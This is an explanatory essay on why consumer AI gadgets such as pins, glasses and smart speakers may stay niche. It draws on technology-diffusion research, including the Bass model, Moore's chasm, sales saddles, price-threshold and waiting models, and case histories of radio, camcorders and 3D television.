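# Why consumer AI devices often stay niche: what the history of technology adoption shows

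## What counts as mass adoption and how it is measured

Technology adoption is people taking up a new product, and diffusion is the spread of that product through a population over time. Researchers have studied both since the 1940s, starting with hybrid seed corn on Iowa farms and moving on to refrigerators, television sets, personal computers and mobile phones. Consumer AI devices are more recent. They include pins and pendants that let the wearer talk to an AI assistant, glasses with microphones and usually a camera, and speakers that answer spoken questions. Many consumer products, with and without AI, have attracted keen buyers and then stalled, although whether a particular product has stalled depends a lot on what is counted.

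A niche product sells to a limited group with a special interest or need, and it can do so profitably for decades. A mass-market product has reached households that have no particular interest in technology. There is no agreed border between the two, but 10% and 50% of households are useful thresholds from the research literature. *Wider Gaps in a Flatter World?* (Sood and Van den Bulte, 2016) tracked how long 15 consumer durables (long-lasting household goods) took to reach each threshold in 86 countries between 1977 and 2010. The gap between rich and poor countries in the time to 10% did not change over the period, while the gap in the time to 50% grew, so how quickly a product reached the first tenth of households was a poor guide to how quickly it reached half.

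By that measure, a product that settles below 10% of households is niche, and one that passes 50% is clearly mass-market. A product between those levels can be a good business without being a common possession.

### Five ways to count

Companies and analysts report adoption in at least five ways, and one figure can be several times another for the same device. In a hypothetical country of 100 million households, 15 million own a total of 20 million units of a smart speaker at the start of the year. During the year, the maker ships 12 million more, and shops sell 10 million of those. Of the speakers sold, 6 million go to homes that already have one. Another 3 million old speakers break or are thrown away, all in homes that keep at least one other.

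| Measure | What it counts | The imagined speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments | Units the maker sends to shops in a period | 12 million |
| Sales | Units that customers buy in a period | 10 million |
| Installed base | Units in owners' hands | 27 million |
| Penetration | Share of households that own at least one | 19% |
| Active use | Owners who still use it, say weekly | 9.5% of households, if half the owning homes do |

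A company could truthfully announce 12 million shipments even if fewer than one home in ten used its device in a given week. Shipments could also rise the next year without increasing penetration, if all the new units went to existing owners.

Real figures for mobile phones show the same problem. *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models* (Peres, Muller and Mahajan, 2010) reports that some 4 billion people used them at the end of 2008, and that "penetration" had passed 100% in several developed countries. It could pass 100% because it measured phones or lines per person, not the share of people who had one, and many people had more than one handset or number.

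Adoption rates also depend on whether they count households or people. One kitchen speaker can serve a family of four, but a pair of glasses serves one wearer, so reaching 10% of households is different from reaching 10% of adults. An AI chatbot needs no new hardware, so active use is the only sensible measure. Even then, the share of people who have ever tried one can be much larger than the share who use it daily.

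Of the five measures, active use comes closest to what most people mean by adoption, but it cannot be measured from sales records. Ownership and use can move in opposite directions. Sood and Van den Bulte cite work by Comin and Mestieri Ferrer on 25 production technologies over two centuries, which found that the lag before new technologies reached poor countries shrank, while the difference in how intensively people used them grew.

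### Adopter groups and product attributes

Much of the everyday vocabulary of adoption, especially "early adopter", comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (third edition, 1983), Rogers divided adopters into five groups by how early they take up an innovation. Innovators are the first 2.5%, followed by early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). He described the groups, in the same order, as venturesome, respectable, deliberate, sceptical and traditional. Earlier adopters tend to have more education and higher social status than later ones, though Rogers found no consistent difference in age.

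Rogers's percentages for each group are a convention, not measurements. He assumed that adoption dates form a bell curve around an average date, and he divided the curve at intervals of one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. People who adopt up to one standard deviation before the average date are the early majority, and those who adopt more than two before it are innovators. The group sizes therefore follow from the shape of the curve and are the same for every product. Rogers called the groups "ideal types", meaning simplifications that make comparison possible.

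Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990), in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models*, objected that Rogers gave no reason why the groups should be the same size for every product. They did find some logic in where he divided the groups, because a bell curve bends one standard deviation from the average, where growth in yearly adoptions stops speeding up and begins to slow. But when they looked for the same bends in curves fitted to 11 household durables, the group sizes varied by product. For most groups, black-and-white televisions and electric refrigerators were at opposite ends of the range.

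| Group | Rogers | Black-and-white televisions | Electric refrigerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | 9.5% | 20.0% |
| Early majority | 34% | 32.1% | 29.1% |
| Late majority | 34% | 32.1% | 29.1% |
| Laggards | 16% | 23.5% | 21.4% |

The durations varied far more than the sizes. The early-adopter phase lasted about three years for televisions and more than fourteen for refrigerators.

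Rogers's percentages are shares of the people who eventually adopt a product. They are commonly misread as shares of the whole population, which causes more confusion than the arbitrary cuts between groups. If only 10% of households will ever buy a gadget, its innovators and early adopters are used up at 1.6% of households, and its "early majority" is complete at 5%. Any product with buyers, even a failed one, has an early majority in this sense. So a seller who reaches 16% of households cannot conclude that the majority comes next, and nobody can assign buyers to groups with confidence until the diffusion is over.

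People in the different adopter groups do differ, at least by degree. Mahajan and colleagues used a 1988 survey of subscribers to 23 personal-computer magazines, 834 of whom had adopted a computer. Earlier adopters had higher incomes, used more kinds of software and rated themselves more expert. On average they also used the computer for more hours a week, although the early adopters and the early majority did not differ significantly in usage or expertise. Because the survey covered only magazine subscribers, it cannot show how either group compares with households that had no interest in computers.

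Rogers also listed five attributes of the product itself, which are more useful for working out why a device stalls. Relative advantage is how much better the product seems than whatever it would replace. Compatibility is how well it fits people's habits, values and existing possessions. Complexity is how hard it is to understand and use, and it slows adoption. Ease of trial is how easily people can test the product before buying it. Visibility is how readily other people can see its benefits. People nearby can see that someone is wearing AI glasses, for example, but can't hear the answers the glasses give. All five attributes depend on how potential buyers perceive the product, which may differ from the engineers' view.

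The list is more a checklist than a theory. A seller can't use it to work out how much advantage would make up for a given amount of complexity, and after a product fails, it is easy to find an attribute to blame.

### The Bass model

The standard mathematical account of diffusion comes from Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*. Bass started from the assumption that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. In its year-by-year form the model is a single line:

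new adopters in a year = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

M is the number of people who will ever adopt, N is the number who had adopted by the start of the year, and M − N is the number still to adopt. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the yearly chance that one of the remaining people adopts for reasons unconnected with other owners, such as advertising. The coefficient of imitation, q, determines how much the chance of adopting rises as ownership spreads. It multiplies N/M, the share of eventual adopters who already own the product.

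Hauser, Tellis and Griffin (2006), in *Research on Innovation*, put the average p (outside influence) across the literature at about 0.03 and the average q (imitation) at about 0.4, though q varies a lot from case to case. Suppose p = 0.03, q = 0.38 and the market has M = 100 potential adopters. The number who have already adopted, N, is zero at launch, so the first year brings 0.03 × 100 = 3 adopters. The second year brings (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.03) × 97, or about 4, of whom about three come from outside influence and one from imitation. In the eighth year, imitation accounts for more than nine of about eleven new adopters.

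Bass wrote the model in continuous time, where each new owner starts to influence others at once. New adoptions then peak at ln(q/p) / (p + q), which is about 6.2 years here, when 46 of the 100 people have adopted. The year-by-year calculation peaks later, in the eighth year, because each year's buyers influence nobody until the next year. After the peak, new adoptions fall because few people are left to adopt.

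The early part of the curve is less informative than one might hope. A market three times as large as the one above, with outside influence a third as strong (p = 0.01) and the same q, would have the same initial rate of adoption.

| Year | New adopters, M = 100, p = 0.03 | New adopters, M = 300, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 9.9 |

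For two or three years, an analyst could not tell these two markets apart in real sales data, because holidays and stock shortages would hide the difference. Yet in continuous time one market peaks at about 11 adopters a year and the other at about 30. Hauser and colleagues note that, in practice, estimates from six years of data may differ greatly from estimates from eight. To fit the model well, an analyst needs data that covers both the early jump in sales and the later slowdown, and by then little is left to forecast.

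The model also omits several things that matter a great deal for a struggling device, including price and all other marketing decisions, yet it fits most sales histories well. Muller and Peres, in *Innovation Diffusion*, recount how Bass and two colleagues later explained this with a version that includes price and advertising. When both change by a steady percentage each year, that version reduces to the original. A good fit is therefore no evidence that price is unimportant, since price may simply have fallen at a steady rate.

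A good fit also doesn't prove that people imitate one another. Peres and colleagues explain that a competing school of researchers derives the same S-shaped curve from differences in buyers' income and patience. As the price drops, successive groups of buyers adopt the product without needing to talk to one another.

The model also leaves out abandonment. It counts only first purchases, so N can rise but never fall, and a person who puts the device in a drawer after a month counts as much as one who uses it every day. Nor can the model represent products that never catch on. Imitation starts on the first day and M is set in advance, so with positive p and q every product eventually reaches its whole market. For AI pins and pendants, the period that matters is the one before takeoff, the first year in which sales jump sharply. Muller and Peres call the model "agnostic" about what happens before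 takeoff.

### The missing failures

These gaps reflect a problem with the evidence, because most diffusion data describe products that succeeded. Bass tested the model on eleven durables, including televisions, refrigerators and steam irons, all of which had sold widely enough to provide a sales history to fit. The averages for p and q come from studies with the same bias. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications from just 15 articles and had to allow for different researchers using the same data.

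Rogers wrote in *Diffusion of Innovations* that "we know too much about innovation successes, and not enough about innovation failures," even though the field had produced more than 3,000 publications by then. He called this problem pro-innovation bias. Sponsors of diffusion research often promote the innovation being studied, and researchers who choose their own topics tend to pick whatever is spreading fast. Products that people rejected or gave up also leave few traces to study, unlike products that spread.

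Later work has reduced the bias without removing it. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis (1997) complained that diffusion researchers often use data only from takeoff onward, and they went back to each product's launch. But according to Peres and colleagues, their sample consisted of 31 successful categories. Sood and Van den Bulte left out every case in which they could not observe the year a product reached 1% of households, which excluded any product that never reached 1%. They had sound statistical reasons, since launch dates are unreliable. Three earlier studies of American microwave ovens used launch dates up to 11 years apart.

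Studying only successful products can mislead a company about its own chances. If 20 of 100 new gadgets eventually take off, on average in their sixth year, a researcher who studies only those 20 will correctly report that average. A company with flat sales in year five might wrongly find it encouraging, even though most gadgets with flat sales at that point never take off. Data on the successes can show how long takeoff took, but estimating how likely it is requires counting the failures too.

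Rogers recommended studying innovations while they are still spreading and comparing each success with a failure. AI devices are roughly at that stage now, and an adoption curve alone will not explain why one of them stalls.

There are six competing explanations for why devices stay niche. The consultant Geoffrey Moore argued that enthusiasts and ordinary buyers want different products, so success with the first group does little to win the second. Another view is that ordinary buyers want much the same thing as enthusiasts but are waiting for a lower price. A new device may also lose to the phone that people already own, which does most of the same jobs well enough. Or the hardware may be sound but lack software, services and other users. A fifth explanation is that most failed devices met no lasting need, and their owners stopped using them once the novelty had gone. Finally, social norms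 may keep a device off the mass market, because people hesitate to wear or use in public something that makes bystanders uncomfortable.

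## The view that enthusiasts and ordinary buyers want different products

Geoffrey Moore made this argument in *Crossing the Chasm* (1991), a guide for companies selling new technology, mainly to other businesses. He added a break to Rogers's bell curve of adopters after the first 16%, between the early adopters and the early majority. This break is the chasm, and it separates the early market from the main market.

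According to Moore, enthusiasts are interested in the technology itself and in what it might let them do, and they accept high prices, poor reliability and missing support to get it early (summarised in Muller and Yogev, 2006, *When does the majority become a majority?*). Moore called the first ordinary buyers pragmatists. They want something that already works, at a reasonable price, and won't bet on how the technology turns out. They also fear ending up with a product that is hard to use, badly supported or on the losing side of a standards war, according to Van den Bulte and Joshi (2006) in *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators*.

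Pragmatists discount what enthusiasts tell them, because someone who enjoys fiddling with a gadget until it works will happily recommend one that needs fiddling with. A pragmatist would rather hear from another pragmatist, but at first none of them owns the product, so each waits for another to buy it first. Once the enthusiasts have bought theirs, sales can stop, even though the owners are delighted and both groups have behaved reasonably.

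Companies struggle to see this problem because nearly all their customers in the first few years are enthusiasts, whose requests steer the product away from what ordinary buyers want. For *Blazing Saddles*, Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues (2006) interviewed 30 senior managers at Israeli technology firms, who reported that extra features attracted early adopters, while the main market preferred fewer features and more stability.

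Skipping the enthusiasts doesn't work either, judging by one firm in those interviews. Friendly Robotics made a self-steering lawnmower and took it straight to department stores. Ordinary shoppers weren't ready for it, and the enthusiasts who might have bought it don't look for electronics there. Lawnmowers sell seasonally in the United States, so by the time the firm understood its mistake, it had no money left to fix it.

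Moore's break contradicts the older view that early adopters are respected people whom others copy. High Tech Strategies' *Chasm Crossing Confusion*, a consultancy's article sympathetic to Moore, lists Rogers's lack of support for the idea among the reasons people misunderstand it. The evidence was also thin at first. Goldenberg and colleagues point out that Moore relied on his own experience and a few anecdotes. He was also inconsistent about whom pragmatists trust. Van den Bulte and Joshi found that he advised companies to satisfy "visionaries", his name for ambitious early adopters, so that they could serve as references for pragmatists. On the next page he wrote that "pragmatists think visionaries are dangerous" and that visionaries make poor references.

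Moore argues that the product must change before ordinary buyers will want it, and that communication breaks down between enthusiasts and everyone else. Researchers have mostly tested the second claim, because a breakdown in communication should be visible in sales figures.

### How weak communication produces a dip

In *Riding the Saddle*, Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002) proposed that the early market and the main market adopt at different rates. They predicted that if enthusiasts influence ordinary buyers only weakly, sales will go through a "saddle", a deep, lasting fall followed by a recovery past the old peak.

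The version of the model in *Blazing Saddles* applies Bass's equation to each market separately. In year-by-year form it is:

new early-market adopters = (p₁ + q₁ × N₁/M₁) × (M₁ − N₁)

new main-market adopters = (q₂ × N₂/M + c × N₁/M) × (M₂ − N₂)

As in Bass's equation, p is outside influence and q is imitation. The number 1 marks the early market and 2 the main market. M without a number is the two markets together, and c is the influence of early-market owners on main-market buyers. The main market has no term for outside influence because the researchers had too few years of data to estimate every parameter, so they set that one to zero.

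Their average estimates for five product categories were p₁ = 0.02, q₁ = 0.75, q₂ = 0.5 and c = 0.07, with 16% of eventual adopters in the early market. The table applies those values to a market of 100 million eventual adopters, except in the last column, where c is 0.5 and main-market buyers therefore give equal weight to enthusiasts and to one another.

| Year | Early market (millions) | Main market (millions) | Total, weak communication | Total, strong communication |
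|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 11.2 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 12.8 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 12.0 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 9.9 |

With weak communication, yearly adoption peaks in year 7, falls by about 14%, and passes its earlier peak in year 11. The fall occurs because the early market runs out of buyers before the main market has enough owners to spread the product by itself. With strong communication, adoption rises every year until year 10.

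The product and people's tastes are the same in both columns, and only the influence of enthusiasts on everyone else differs. *Riding the Saddle* reports the same pattern in simulations of individual consumers. More than half of the simulated products had a saddle when communication between the markets was weak, and fewer than 5% did when it was almost as strong as communication within each market.

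### How often real sales dip

Goldenberg and colleagues studied sales of 32 American consumer electronics products and found a saddle in one-third to one-half of cases. Under their strict definition, sales had to fall at least 20% below the first peak, and under a looser one, at least 10%. Both definitions required the trough to last at least two years and end with sales above the old peak.

*Blazing Saddles* used American sales up to 2002 for seven categories, taken from a list in *The Economist* to avoid accusations of choosing convenient cases. Sales dipped in six: personal computers, video recorders, video games, cordless phones, CD players and answering machines. The two-market model reproduced the dip in the first four but produced only a delay for CD players and answering machines.

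Mobile phone sales never dipped for as long as a year. Goldenberg and colleagues concluded that this market had never split into enthusiasts and everyone else. Earlier research had divided it into business and personal users, and each group probably contained both early and late buyers. Mobile phones started as expensive business tools and became one of the most widely owned products in the world, apparently without a chasm, so not every new technology has to cross one.

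A market can also have two groups without any visible dip. Muller and Yogev fitted almost the same model to 35 American products and judged that 26 had two-market structures, 16 of them with a saddle. On average, main-market buyers began to outnumber early-market buyers when 16% of eventual adopters had bought, which is where Moore put the chasm. But the figure ranged from 3% for colour televisions to 33% for CD players, so the average is a poor guide to where a particular device stands.

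These estimates call for caution because they rest on unit sales, which include replacements and second purchases. *Blazing Saddles* puts the main market for cordless phones at 562 million units, in a country that then had fewer than 300 million people. At least part of the second rise in sales must therefore have come from homes that already had a cordless phone.

The size of the early market is also uncertain. *Blazing Saddles* estimates that it was about 15% of the total market for personal computers. Van den Bulte and Joshi used a similar model with data on the share of households that had a computer, and estimated the equivalent group at 65%, which is too large to be a fringe of hobbyists.

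Moore's claim that pragmatists listen only to pragmatists fits the evidence even less well. Muller and Yogev estimated that for 13 of 26 products, including colour televisions and fax machines, each early-market owner had more influence on the main market than each main-market owner did. They stress that enthusiasts influenced one another much more than they influenced ordinary buyers, which is true for most of the products but doesn't show which owners influenced ordinary buyers more.

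### Three rival causes

The Israeli managers were not sure about the cause either. Nearly all of them knew Moore's book, 22 of the 30 had experienced a saddle, and 25 thought their customers fell into two distinct groups. Yet only 11 blamed the saddle on the gap between those groups. Others pointed to early orders from customers who only wanted to try the product, announcements by large competitors that made buyers wait, changing standards, and bad reports from the first users. Their doubts were reasonable, though this was a small group of the researchers' acquaintances and contacts who sold mostly to businesses.

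*Getting a Grip on the Saddle* (Chandrasekaran and Tellis, 2011) compares the chasm with two other possible causes of a saddle in sales. Households put off buying expensive goods in a recession, and buyers may wait when a better version or a rival standard seems close. The data covered ten products in 19 rich countries (16 in Europe, plus Japan, Canada and the United States) between 1950 and 2008. Each product in each country counted as one case, and a saddle began when sales fell for at least two years in a row and by at least 10%.

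| | Information and entertainment | Kitchen and laundry | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | DVD players, personal computers, video recorders, video cameras | Dishwashers, dryers, freezers, microwave ovens, refrigerators, washing machines | 10 |
| Cases that had taken off | 59 | 97 | 156 |
| Cases in which a saddle began | 52 | 96 | 148 |
| Average years from takeoff to saddle | 6.8 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
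| Average penetration when it began | 26% | 33% | 30% |
| Average fall at the lowest point | 32% | 28% | 29% |
| Cases that passed the old peak | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| Average years until they did | 6.6 | 8.4 | 7.9 |

The averages for the depth of the fall and the time to recovery cover only the 120 cases that recovered.

To compare the causes, the researchers estimated the chance that a saddle would begin in a given year if none had begun yet. They used national output to track recessions and American patents to track technological change, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited often.

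The chasm was harder to measure, since sales records don't show who talked to whom. The researchers reasoned that if a break separates groups of buyers, it should come at about the same penetration for a given product in every country. For each country, they averaged the penetration levels at which the product's saddle had begun elsewhere, then checked whether a saddle became more likely as ownership approached that average.

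For information and entertainment products, a saddle was more likely when a country's penetration was close to the average. The estimated chance was more than a quarter lower in a country ten percentage points away from the average than in a country right at it. Technological change also raised the chance, while recessions made no clear difference. For kitchen and laundry products, a contracting economy roughly doubled the chance of a saddle and technological change also raised it, but closeness to the average penetration had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that electronics buyers differ more from one another, and that household appliances generally cost more and so suffer more in a recession.

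The evidence of a chasm for electronics held in all the alternative tests, although it was weaker in some. The contrast between electronics and kitchen products was less stable. The effect of technology on electronics disappeared in two tests, and evidence of a chasm for kitchen products appeared in two.

Even the stable result has other possible explanations. If a new generation of computers made buyers everywhere hesitate at once, countries where computers had spread at a similar pace would stall at a similar penetration, even without a break in communication. The timing fits this explanation, since all 15 computer saddles began within about eight years. Sales could also stall at a similar penetration because the households that can afford the product have already bought it. Chandrasekaran and Tellis had no data on prices, advertising or distribution, and they describe their chasm measure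 as a proxy.

### Pauses and failures

None of this research covers products that failed early. Chandrasekaran and Tellis studied only products that had taken off and deliberately left out those that "simply failed". Takeoff came early in Golder and Tellis's sample of successful American products, when an average of 1.7% of the potential market had bought, according to Muller and Peres. The saddle data therefore don't include gadgets that stalled before takeoff, as a pin or pendant might.

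The high count of saddles also supports Moore's argument less than it seems to. If 148 of 156 products that had taken off went through a saddle, then a saddle is normal for successful products and cannot explain why other products fail. Of the 148, 120 passed their old sales peak before the data ended, and the others did not all fail in the usual sense. Sales of video recorders in Spain and Portugal picked up after the dip but never regained their peak, probably because DVD players had arrived.

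Saddles also tend to come too late to match Moore's chasm. The chasm comes after the first 16% of eventual adopters, whereas the average electronics saddle began when 26% of all households already owned the product. For those to be the same point, the eventual market would have to be larger than the number of households. The timing varied widely, and some saddles began early enough to fit, but a typical one began after the product had already reached many ordinary homes.

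A dip in sales may not require two separate groups of buyers. Van den Bulte and Joshi divided buyers into influentials, who keep up with new developments, and imitators, who follow others. They tested the model on 33 sets of data, including 19 music CDs, an antibiotic and household computers. It fitted better than Bass's model where they had expected two groups, but only about as well as a model in which buyers differ by degree. Sales totals therefore can't establish a gap between two kinds of buyer.

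They also showed that a dip caused by weak influence between groups can end without any change to the product, as in the table above. This contradicts Moore's advice. However, they added that the company does have to change the product if ordinary buyers find the product itself unacceptable.

Some dips have nothing to do with ordinary buyers. When companies began to sell internet access in France in 1996, many university users who had been online only through an academic network signed up at once. This pent-up demand made new subscriptions unusually high that year. They fell in 1997 and rose again from 1998.

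A fall after a strong start, such as the 2026 slowdown in AI glasses, could be a pause, a sign that the product suits only enthusiasts, or the end of a rush by people who had been waiting for it. To tell which, researchers would need data on individuals, including who bought the product, whom they listened to, and why others didn't buy. Muller and Peres say diffusion research has been moving in that direction, but they find hardly any evidence on how many other owners a person needs to see before buying a product whose value depends on how many people use it.

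### Radio in the 1920s

Sales curves also don't show what people were buying, so they can't test Moore's claim that the product has to change. The history of a single product can test it, and American radio is a good example because its early and later buyers bought very different things.

In 1920 a typical radio owner was a hobbyist, often with a home-made set. The cheapest kind, the crystal set, needed no power, but listeners had to move a fine wire around on the crystal to find a sensitive spot, and the sound was so faint that they used headphones. Sets with vacuum tubes were more powerful, but they needed several batteries, commonly including an acid-filled one like a car's, and had several dials to adjust. For many hobbyists the difficulty was part of the fun, and they stayed up at night trying to pick up the most distant station they could.

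The electrical manufacturer Westinghouse opened the station KDKA in Pittsburgh in November 1920, largely to create demand for its receivers. Its first broadcast gave the results of the presidential election. Hundreds of other stations followed within two years. Over the decade, manufacturers put the components inside a cabinet that could stand in a living room, replaced the headphones with a loudspeaker so a family could listen together, and simplified the tuning. By the late 1920s, a set could run on household current. NBC, founded in 1926, brought regular network programmes to stations across the country. By the 1930 census, about 40% of American homes had a radio.

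This fits Moore's claim about the product well. Hobbyists had been content with parts, batteries and faint signals, while the sets that filled living rooms were finished products that took little skill to use. His claim about communication fits less well, because enthusiasts helped to start the boom. KDKA grew out of record concerts that Frank Conrad, a Westinghouse engineer, had been broadcasting to fellow amateurs from his garage. Westinghouse took notice when a local department store advertised sets for listening to the concerts. Anyone who visited a hobbyist could also put on the headphones and judge radio without having to trust an enthusiast's opinion.

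Radio sets and programmes improved in the same years, so we can't tell from radio's history how much the better sets mattered on their own. A family that bought its first radio in 1928 may have been waiting for a set with a loudspeaker and a power cord, or for better programmes.

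## The view that ordinary buyers are waiting for a lower price

Many economists explain slow adoption by saying that ordinary buyers want the same product as enthusiasts but want it less, or have less money, so they buy it later, at a lower price. A family that bought its first radio in 1928, for example, may simply have been waiting until it could afford one. On this view, sellers have to lower the price, but they don't have to redesign the product or win over a new kind of customer, as Geoffrey Moore argued they must.

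Economists call this a threshold model. Each person has a highest price they would pay, known as their willingness to pay, and buys when the price drops below it, whatever other people do.

### An S-curve without imitation

Suppose that willingness to pay for a new gadget follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Most people would then pay a modest amount and a few would pay a great deal. If the median is $200 and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.8, the share of people who would buy at a price P is:

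share = 1 − Φ(ln(P/200) / 0.8)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. At $700 the expression in brackets is 1.57, and about 6% of the curve lies above that point. So about 6% of people would buy at $700, 31% at $300 and 50% at $200.

The next table assumes that the gadget costs $1,000 in its first year and gets 20% cheaper every year after that.

| Year | Price | New buyers that year | Share who have bought |
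|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | $640 | 3.1% | 7.3% |
| 5 | $410 | 6.5% | 18.5% |
| 7 | $262 | 9.9% | 36.8% |
| 9 | $168 | 11.1% | 58.7% |
| 11 | $107 | 9.1% | 78.2% |

New purchases peak in year nine, when the price drops below the median, and the last column follows the same S-shaped curve as the Bass model. The first buyers are richer or more eager than later ones, but buyers vary along one continuous scale, so no chasm separates the two groups.

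The forecast depends on how much the gadget is worth to people who haven't bought it, and early sales give little information about that. If 80% of people would not use it even if it were free, and the other 20% have the thresholds above, 1.2% of people would buy at $700. The same 1.2% would buy if everyone had some use for the gadget but the median threshold were $115. At $100, 16% of people would buy in the first case and 57% in the second. A seller with disappointing sales at $700 can't tell which case applies without cutting the price or finding out what non-buyers would do with the product.

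### Prices at takeoff

The best-known evidence for the price view comes from *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis's study of takeoff. The 16 categories introduced after the Second World War took off on average six years after launch, when the price had fallen to 63% of its launch level and penetration had reached 1.7%. Many products took off at prices near $1,000, $500 or $100. Golder and Tellis used price, penetration and launch year to predict the date of takeoff, with an average error of 1.2 years for forecasts made a year ahead and 1.9 years for those made at launch.

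Sales rose by more than 400% on average at takeoff, which a steady fall in price doesn't easily explain. In the invented example, the number of new buyers never grows by more than about 62% a year. Fivefold growth in year three would require the price to drop from $800 to about $475 in a single year. Many people may have thresholds at round numbers, so that a cut from $520 to $499 brings in many buyers, but the round numbers in the study are in the dollars of the day, and inflation changed what $500 was worth over the decades it covered. Sellers also like to set round prices, whether or not their customers have such thresholds.

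Golder and Tellis warned that their explanatory variables suffer from endogeneity bias, meaning they may partly result from what they are supposed to explain. A company that expects sales to grow may cut its price in advance, and making more units usually lowers the cost of each one, so a lower price can be a result of growing demand as well as a cause. Golder and Tellis added that takeoff may also depend on a product's advantage over its substitutes and on whether complements are available. Their average of 63% covers only products that succeeded.

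Price seems to matter after takeoff as well. Golder and Tellis (2004), in *Growing, Growing, Gone*, studied 30 categories and found that sales typically grew by 45% a year for eight years, a nearly twentyfold increase. Sales then fell by 15% and stayed below their peak for five years, much like the saddles other researchers had found. On average, this slowdown began at 34% penetration, about half the level the product eventually reached. The slowdown was less likely when prices were falling steeply, which fits a threshold model, in which each price cut makes the product affordable to new buyers.

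Products whose sales jumped more at takeoff tended to have bigger falls in sales later. Golder and Tellis explained this pattern by informational cascades, in which people treat other people's purchases as evidence that a product is worth having. If people follow one another into a market and then out of it, a bigger jump would lead to a bigger fall. A deep price cut could also produce this pattern by using up most of the willing buyers at once.

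Other researchers doubt that price causes takeoff at all. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, studied 30 American consumer and industrial products and found that the entry of new firms explained the timing of takeoff better than price did. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, Agarwal said, "Price itself is unimportant in causing sales in the market to take off." Agarwal and Bayus argue that the first versions of a product are primitive, and that competitors improve it until many more people want it.

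Entry has the same weakness as price, since firms tend to enter markets they expect to grow. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, tried to address this by estimating entry and price together, because each affects the other. They found that competition from new firms lowered prices, but that rapidly falling prices discouraged other firms from entering. A company that cuts its price too quickly could therefore delay takeoff by deterring competitors who would have improved the product.

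It is hard to tell how much falling prices contributed to the takeoff in personal computer sales. According to Bayus and colleagues, prices fell by an average of 20% a year between 1974 and 1982, but sales took off only in 1982, when they rose by 291% to more than 3 million. Throughout those years, new firms had also kept entering the market, and the computers had improved.

### Why it can pay to wait

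Buyers of electronics know that next year's model will probably be better and cheaper, so they may wait even when a product is already worth more to them than it costs. The simple threshold model assumes that they would buy it right away. Suppose a camcorder is worth $20 a month to a family for the next five years, or $1,200 in all, and the price is $930. The family would gain $270 by buying it now. But if the price will be $890 next month, the family can save $40 by waiting and give up only $20 worth of use. Leaving interest aside, the family should keep waiting until the price is falling by less than $20 a month.

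Gowrisankaran and Rysman (2009) built a full model of this choice in *Dynamics of Consumer Demand for New Durable Goods*. Each month, a household in the model compares the camcorders on sale with the value of waiting, given how it expects prices and features to change. It can also replace an old camcorder later. Gowrisankaran and Rysman fitted the model to monthly American sales of 343 different digital camcorders between 2000 and 2006, when the average price fell from $930 to $380 and the average number of pixels nearly doubled.

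They concluded that early sales were low in large part because people were waiting. When they simulated households that expected no further improvement, sales drifted down over the period instead of growing rapidly, because the keenest buyers no longer held back. The model also implies that people respond differently to temporary and permanent price changes. If all camcorders cost 1% more for one month, sales that month fall by 2.55%, but 44% of the lost sales come back within a year. If the increase is permanent, sales in the first month fall by only 1.23%, because waiting doesn't help.

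A falling price can hold sales back if buyers wait for it to fall further. A simple threshold model predicts that sales will rise steadily as the price drops, but a model that includes waiting predicts the largest increase when the price stops dropping.

Gowrisankaran and Rysman inferred all this from sales and did not ask people why they had waited. Their model also leaves out learning and the influence of neighbours, so some households it treats as waiting may have known little about camcorders. As a rough check, they added a time trend to stand in for such effects, and it made little difference.

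Most households that didn't buy a digital camcorder were not close to buying one. By 2006 the average price had fallen by 59%, yet roughly 90% of the market had never bought one. Households with little interest in camcorders valued the much better and cheaper selection of 2006 far less than keen households had valued the selection of 2000. Waiting can explain why a product starts slowly, but that doesn't mean everyone who hasn't bought one is waiting.

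### 3D television

Gowrisankaran and Rysman open their paper with advice from *Consumer Reports* not to rush into buying a 3D television, because prices would keep dropping. Makers had introduced the sets in 2010, and prices did drop. The sets also showed ordinary programmes, so the price of 3D was the premium over a similar set without it. This makes 3D television a good test of the view that buyers are waiting for a lower price.

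The shopping site Retrevo compared 3D and non-3D sets of about the same size. According to TV Technology's *3-D TV mid-term progress*, Retrevo found that the average premium for 3D on a 47- to 50-inch screen fell from just over $900 in July 2010 to $400 a year later, and it expected a premium of $150 to $200 by the 2011 holidays. The market research firm NPD compared the average prices of all sets with and without 3D each February. The Independent reported NPD's figures for LCD sets, and Home Media Magazine reported those for plasma.

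| Sets compared | Premium in 2010 | Premium in 2011 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47- to 50-inch (Retrevo, July) | just over $900 | $400 | about 56% |
| All LCD (NPD, February) | $2,089 | $1,194 | 43% |
| All plasma (NPD, February) | $2,070 | $611 | 70% |

NPD's premiums are much larger because they include the cost of a bigger screen. The Los Angeles Times (2011) noted that makers often offered 3D only on their larger sets. Retrevo's figures are closer to what buyers paid for 3D itself.

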